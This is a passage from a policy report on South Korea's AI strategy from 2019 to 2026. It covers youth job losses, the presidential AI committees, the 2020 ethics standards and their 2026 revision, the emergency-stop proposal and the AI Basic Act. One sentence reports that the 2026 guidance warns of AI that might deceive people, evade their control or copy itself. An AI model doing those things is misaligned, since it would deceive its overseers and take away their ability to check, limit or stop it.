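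The Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution has no documented part in any of the 30 training and job measures, apart from its general duty to inspect the strategy's results. The education ministry aligned its training plan of 11 November 2019 with ten tasks for investment in people that a different body, the Presidential Committee on Jobs, had set out that April. Ministries were to present their more detailed training plans at meetings chaired by the president.

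The government's target for the safety net was a higher life satisfaction score in the OECD's Better Life Index, which depends on far more than AI policy. South Korea scored 5.9 points in 2019, and the government wanted 6.5 points and a place in the top 20 by 2022, then 7 points by 2030. It set no target for how many displaced workers should find new jobs or how much of their former pay they should earn.

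### The forecasts and the job market since

The forecasts the government cited in 2019 differed widely, partly because they measured different things. The OECD put the automation rate for South Korean jobs at around 10%, while the accounting firm PwC expected 22% by the mid-2030s. McKinsey estimated that machines could take over 27% of working hours by 2030. It also expected 7 million existing jobs to disappear and 7.3 million new ones to appear. The government concluded that AI would mainly replace simple, repetitive work.

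The Bank of Korea has since found the clearest job losses among young people in knowledge work. *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소* (홍, 2026) reported that the number of jobs held by young people fell by 285,000 between 2022 and 2026, and that 268,000 of these (94%) were in industries highly exposed to AI. Young people's employment fell by 31.4% in information services and by 16.6% in programming and related work. The 94% share is hard to interpret without knowing how many young people worked in the exposed industries to begin with, and the country's low birthrate also reduces the number of young workers. A comparison with older workers is more informative, since people in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries.

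A university degree no longer protects young people from unemployment as it did. Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, young graduates had a slightly lower unemployment rate than young people with less education, by a broad measure that includes people who want more work. Since then, the rate has averaged 9.4% for graduates and 8.5% for those with less education.

The bank did not conclude that AI was the main cause. Companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, already preferred experienced applicants, and had moved to remote work, which makes it harder for beginners to learn from colleagues. Oh Sam-il, who leads the bank's employment research team, said that AI accelerates or amplifies these changes. Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026) reports that youth employment fell severely in industries that use AI to replace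 human work, while the effect was limited where AI assists people.

Total employment has been more favorable, and so far closer to McKinsey's net gain. Occupations highly exposed to generative AI added 247,000 jobs in the three years from 2023, though about 80% of them were in the capital region and employment among people in their twenties weakened everywhere. Manual jobs have long been declining, as the government expected, but the bank attributes this to robots and to people's reluctance to do such work. It fears larger losses outside the capital if AI-controlled machines improve.

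Much of the 2019 safety net was therefore a poor fit for the people now in difficulty. Unemployment benefit requires at least 180 days of insured work, so a graduate who has never been hired cannot claim it. The job-seeking allowance suits these graduates better, especially because its income limit is higher for young people, but it ends after six months. In October 2026 the bank reported that 88% of young people who hoped to join a large company had not found a job in the better-paid, more secure part of the labor market within a year. More of them were taking temporary or part-time work, according to *AI에 밀리고 경력직에 치이고⋯저임금 일자리 내몰린 청년들* (홍, 2026).

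In its August study, the bank recommended training that combines real work with guidance from experienced staff, instead of general lessons in how to use AI. It also wanted subsidies to reward companies for training young people rather than for how many they hire. The government had set its retraining target as a share of courses, so the labor ministry could have reached 15% without any trainee gaining the work experience that employers now ask for.

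## AI ethics, AI law and the committee's oversight, 2020 to 2022

The government had set its targets in datasets, graduates and training courses, and it wanted the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution to check whether the ministries met them. In the strategy's chapter on governance, the South Korean government gave the committee four duties:

- set up a system for the ministries to work together;
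- help them draw up follow-up plans, and regularly inspect and evaluate the results;
- check and manage the resources for carrying out the plans;
- lead public discussion, for example through regulatory hackathons for particular industries.

The government did not specify what the committee could do if a ministry missed a target or ignored the committee's advice. It also planned separate meetings, chaired by the president, where ministries would present their strategies and review their own performance. A ministry that could report directly to the president had little reason to worry about the committee's inspections.

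### Yoon Sung-ro's committee

Yoon Sung-ro, the new chairman, was an AI specialist who had worked as a senior researcher at Intel, according to Ryu. The committee that started under him in March 2020 had more AI experts than before. Bu reported that it planned to focus on regulation, access to data and the public's ability to use AI.

At its plenary meeting on 28 April, the committee admitted that in its first two terms it had failed to lead discussion of sensitive issues such as Tada, a van-hailing service that taxi drivers opposed. The committee's hackathons were meant for conflicts of this kind. The committee also admitted to "not significantly driving substantive changes in government policies", according to Bu's translated report.

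The committee then changed how it worked. It would make recommendations two or three times a year instead of once, and ministries would wait for them before drafting their policies, which they had not done with the AI strategy. The committee would also hold a plenary meeting every quarter to manage AI and other policies, set up special committees on digital healthcare and smart cities, and create a department for the hackathons.

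The committee's work on public discussion included a conference for the strategy's first anniversary. *AI Will Determine the Fate of Nations* (Jo, 2020) covered the conference, where scholars and other experts from South Korea and abroad debated how to respond to AI.

### The AI ethics standards

The strategy called for a code of AI ethics in line with international norms, and the ministry was in charge of it. Starting in April 2020, a research group compared 25 sets of South Korean and foreign principles and wrote a draft. The ministry then consulted academics, companies and civic groups for three months. It published the draft on 27 November, held a public hearing on 7 December and accepted comments by email until 15 December. The committee was to review the text before it became final, according to Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*.

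The final standards have "humanity" as their highest value and rest on three principles:

- **Human dignity.** A human being has a value that no machine can replace, and AI must not harm people's lives or their mental or physical health.
- **The public good of society.** AI should serve the well-being of as many people as possible and be accessible to vulnerable groups.
- **The purposiveness of technology.** AI is a tool for human life. People should develop and use it for that purpose, and by ethical means.

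Ten requirements put these principles into practice:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect for rights and freedoms, including those in international law |
| Privacy | Protection at every stage, and efforts to minimize misuse of personal data |
| Diversity | As little bias and discrimination as possible, and access for vulnerable groups |
| Non-infringement | No use of AI to harm people, and plans for dealing with risks |
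| Publicness | Use of AI for the common good as well as for private happiness |
| Solidarity | Good relations between groups, and consideration for future generations |
| Data management | Use of data only for its intended purpose, and control of its quality and bias |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility among designers, developers, providers and users |
| Safety | Prevention of risks, and efforts to let users control an AI that makes a clear error |
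| Transparency | A suitable level of explanation, and advance notice of how a product uses AI and of its risks |

The standards are voluntary. The government wrote that they should not hold back research or industry, or place unfair burdens on companies that seek a legitimate profit. It did not rank the principles, and left the people affected to settle conflicts between principles through discussion.

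The committee probably did not change the text at its plenary meeting on 23 December. The ministry had sent journalists its press release, with the full standards attached, at 2 p.m. the day before. In it, the ministry credited the experts, the hearing and the public comments, and mentioned the committee only as the place of the announcement. Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions* also describes an announcement at the meeting but no debate.

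The committee could still have asked for changes earlier in December, but the text changed little between November and the plenary meeting. Shin & Kim's summary of the draft has the same three principles and ten requirements as the final version. The third principle seems to have changed most, with the purpose of AI tied to the intentions of its users in the draft and to the needs of human life in the final version. The summary also lacks the final version's demand for an ethical process. Some duties look stricter in the summary, where developers "must" do what they need only try to do under the final version, but the lawyers may have just shortened the sentences.

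The chatbot Lee Luda went online that same December with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted hundreds of thousands of users within a month, and it made discriminatory comments and disclosed other people's personal data. The new standards covered both problems, but they were voluntary and nobody could enforce them. The privacy regulator instead acted under the Personal Information Protection Act, and in April 2021 it fined the developer, ScatterLab, for using private messages without proper consent. It also ruled that repeating whole sentences from these messages in a chatbot was not scientific research, which limited the research exception that civic groups had feared would let companies use almost any data.

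### The 2026 revision

The ministry began to replace the standards on 13 March 2026, when it launched an expert group to draft new principles, as the AI Basic Act requires (MLex, *South Korea starts drafting AI ethics principles to overhaul 2020 guidelines*, 2026). A first draft followed in May (Financial News, *AI Ethics Announcement*, 2026) and the final draft on 14 August (MLex, *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles*, 2026). Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry wanted to take account of generative AI, AI agents and AI in machines such as robots, to which people were handing more decisions.

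The new principles, dated 21 August 2026, keep human dignity and the public good as core values but replace the purposiveness of technology with the sustainability of humanity. Seven principles replace the ten requirements: human-centeredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. They are still voluntary, and the government again declined to rank them.

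The largest change concerns control. In 2020 the government expressly excluded AI that could think and act for itself, and asked only that users be able to control a system after a clear error. The 2026 guidance asks suppliers to provide ways for people to check, limit or stop an AI where necessary, and to keep it within its permissions. It also warns of AI that might deliberately deceive people, evade their control or copy itself.

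### The promised framework law and the emergency stop

One of two large legal changes the government had planned for 2020 was a roadmap for moving AI to negative-list regulation, with definitions broad enough to include new products and evaluation only after launch. A company whose product conflicted with an existing rule could apply for the regulatory sandbox, which grants temporary permits and exemptions. By November 2019 the government had allowed 40 cases in the information technology sandbox, 30 of which required permanent rule changes.

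The other was framework legislation for AI. Under the strategy's outline, it would contain basic principles, support for the industry, a duty for the government to respond to changes in jobs, a basis for ethical standards, and "minimum protection measures". The only example given of these measures was a kill switch, an emergency stop for AI. The strategy also listed unsettled questions, such as whether AI could hold a copyright and whether a court judgment prepared by AI would be valid.

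The Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which matched much of this outline, took effect on 10 December 2020. It requires companies whose technology closely affects people's lives or physical safety to follow technical standards set by the science minister. But the minister had not set any, because the government thought the technology and the market were not ready. In its legal roadmap of 24 December 2020, the government postponed the standards to the second half of 2022. It said they might require, for example, a record of who had used the system and an emergency stop, which had been a minimum requirement within the previous year.

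### The 30-task roadmap

The roadmap contained 30 tasks, each with a responsible ministry and a date. Seventeen dealt with questions common to all AI, such as data, algorithms and liability, and 13 with particular fields, including medicine, finance and public administration. One task, writing the ethics standards, was already complete when the government adopted the roadmap, as the standards had been announced the day before.

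Two of the most urgent tasks were changes planned for the first half of 2021. The privacy regulator would give people the right to demand an explanation of automated decisions and to object to them, a right that until then covered only credit scoring. The culture ministry would allow developers to train AI on copyrighted works without permission, within limits the law would define.

The government was more cautious about regulating companies. It wanted them to check their own algorithms for bias first, and planned guidelines on how much to disclose without giving away trade secrets. It put off nine tasks until 2023 or later, including all three on liability. By then it would also consider whether AI could be a legal person, and whether the state could punish an AI involved in a crime by reprogramming or destroying it.

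None of the roadmap's 30 tasks was to move AI to negative-list regulation. The roadmap mentions that approach only as one the government was already applying across all sectors, where it had found 583 rules to change.

Forty academics and lawyers had identified the tasks in 29 meetings between March and September 2020, and the ministries negotiated the final list in November and December. A meeting chaired by the prime minister then approved it, according to Han's *Legislation to Establish AI Explanation Rights and Algorithm Transparency*. Ministries had until the end of June 2021 to plan their legal changes, and the committee would then review and adjust these plans before anyone drafted a bill. It would also bring together experts, consumers, civic groups and other interested parties to negotiate disputed points.

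In May 2021, before that deadline, the committee counted the roadmap among its achievements. It credited its role as the government's AI committee, according to Cha in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee, '4 Years of Moon Jae-in Government'*. The roadmap's own account of the drafting does not support this, because it names the expert group and the ministries and mentions the committee only in connection with future work. The committee's claim to have prepared the way for the data acts is much stronger.

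### What reached the AI Basic Act

The National Assembly did not pass a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, until 26 December 2024, four years after the roadmap. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the Goethe-Institut's report on AI in South Korea. Several earlier bills had failed. Companies objected to the requirements for high-risk AI in a combined bill of 2023, and civic groups opposed its principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later.

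Some of the ideas of 2019 and 2020 survived this process better than others:

| Idea | Plan in the 2020 roadmap | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics standards | Announced in December 2020 | The act provides for ethics principles, still voluntary |
| Emergency stop | Possible technical standard in 2022 | The act requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, but no general emergency stop |
| Explanation of automated decisions | Change to the privacy act in 2021 | The Assembly changed the privacy act in 2023; the AI Basic Act adds duties for high-impact AI |
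| Approve first, regulate later | No separate task | Included in the bills of 2022 and 2023, but not in the act |
| AI as a legal person | Study from 2023 | Not in the act |
| Training on copyrighted works | Change to the copyright act in 2021 | Still on the government's agenda in 2026 |

The similarities do not prove that the roadmap shaped the act, because lawmakers also studied the European Union's AI Act, which has its own rules for high-risk systems, and the public had become more aware of AI's dangers since Lee Luda. The clearest continuity is in the voluntary ethics principles.

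### The prime minister as co-chairman

In 2021 the prime minister became the committee's co-chairman alongside Yoon Sung-ro, and the committee began supervising national data policy. Koo reports in *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term* that it then had 34 members: the two chairmen, 19 outside experts and 13 government members.

The committee still had 20 outside members, while its government members had risen from six to 14. This made it better suited to settling differences between ministries, since more ministries were represented and the prime minister, who had already chaired the meeting that approved the legal roadmap, could press them to agree. But the outsiders' share of the membership had fallen from 77% to 59%, and the new arrangement lasted little more than a year before the next government decided to end it.

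### The decision to abolish the committee

On 15 July 2022, Lee Jong-ho, the science minister under the new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, presented the plan to abolish the committee as part of a general reduction in government committees. Ten of 25 other, lower-level committees linked to the ministry were also to be abolished. Kim reported that Vice Minister Oh Tae-seok had said on 14 July that the government was looking at how often committees met, whether circumstances had made them unnecessary, and whether others could take over their work.

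Under the first of these criteria, there was a fair case for keeping the committee, at least on its early record of a plenary meeting about every two months. There was a stronger case for abolishing it on the grounds that others could do its work. The ministry had drafted the AI strategy and the ethics standards, and the prime minister had a separate meeting for approving policies that involved several ministries. Without the committee, the government would lose a place where outsiders took part in these decisions and opponents could negotiate before a bill reached the National Assembly.

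Shin Yun-sik, a former chairman of Hanaro Telecom, agreed that the committee had mostly failed but wanted to strengthen it. In *Expand — not dismantle — the committee*, he blamed President Moon for leaving the chair to someone else, which had made the committee little more than an advisory arm of the ministry. He proposed that the president chair it, with the prime minister and an expert as deputies, and that it absorb the Presidential Committee on Jobs. To show why coordination was necessary, he cited a recent case in which the education ministry had hurriedly planned to train 150,000 semiconductor workers on its own, although small chip design companies had the worst shortages.

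Shin's evidence for the committee's failure was weaker. He cited South Korea's 49th place in an IMD ranking based on regulation and labor market flexibility, which no advisory committee could have changed much in five years. He also did not discuss the prime minister's appointment as co-chairman. However, his view that the committee was weak agrees with its own admission in April 2020 that it had changed policy little.

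### The committees chaired by the president

Yoon Suk-yeol's government adopted part of Shin's proposal two years later, in September 2024, when it launched a National AI Committee chaired by the president. The National Assembly impeached Yoon that December. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, launched the National AI Strategy Committee, also chaired by the president, on 8 September 2025.

The AI Basic Act contains articles on the new committee and its functions, according to the version published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). The committee of 2017 rested on a presidential decree, which a new government could repeal without the Assembly. The two bodies also differ in how they relate to the ministries:

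| | Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution | National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Outside expert; joined by the prime minister in 2021 | President |
| Legal basis | Presidential decree | AI Basic Act |
| Role in the national AI plan | Inspection of a plan drafted by the ministry | Drafting of the plan, which names the ministry as co-issuer |
| Link to the ministries | Ministers as members | Also a council of chief AI officers at vice-minister level |

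On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon shut down 709 government systems. Two days later the president ordered the new committee to redesign how the state managed its information systems and to report back to him. The committee had a task force at work by 30 September and issued its plan for the government's AI infrastructure in February 2026. The earlier committee, by contrast, had started its third term by trying to persuade ministries to wait for its recommendations.

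### The action plan of February 2026

The new committee drafted its AI action plan in three months and more than 100 meetings. It then explained the draft to 330 organizations and invited public comments. The final plan, which is also the government's official AI plan for 2026 to 2028, has 99 tasks, almost the same number as the 2019 strategy. But it divides them into 326 recommendations, most of which specify the government body responsible and the quarter they are due. The ministry leads 121 of the recommendations, or 37%, close to its share of the tasks in 2019. The committee assigned nine to itself, including a plan for dividing responsibility for AI, data and technology among the government's chief officers.

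The ministry has also gained authority of its own. Its minister is now a deputy prime minister, and the ministry planned to make this "AI deputy prime minister" the center of AI policy in 2026, according to Digital Today's *KTOA holds 8th AI Future Value Forum, looks at government policy roadmap* (2026). This could help it win other ministries' cooperation but could also make the ministry harder for the committee to control.

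The deadlines make the plan easier to check than the strategy was, although many of them require only another plan. For instance, the ministry had until the end of March 2026 to plan how it would use its new GPUs, and until the end of June to plan for more data centers. Others require a result, such as buying at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028. Of the 326 recommendations, 266 are due by the end of 2026.
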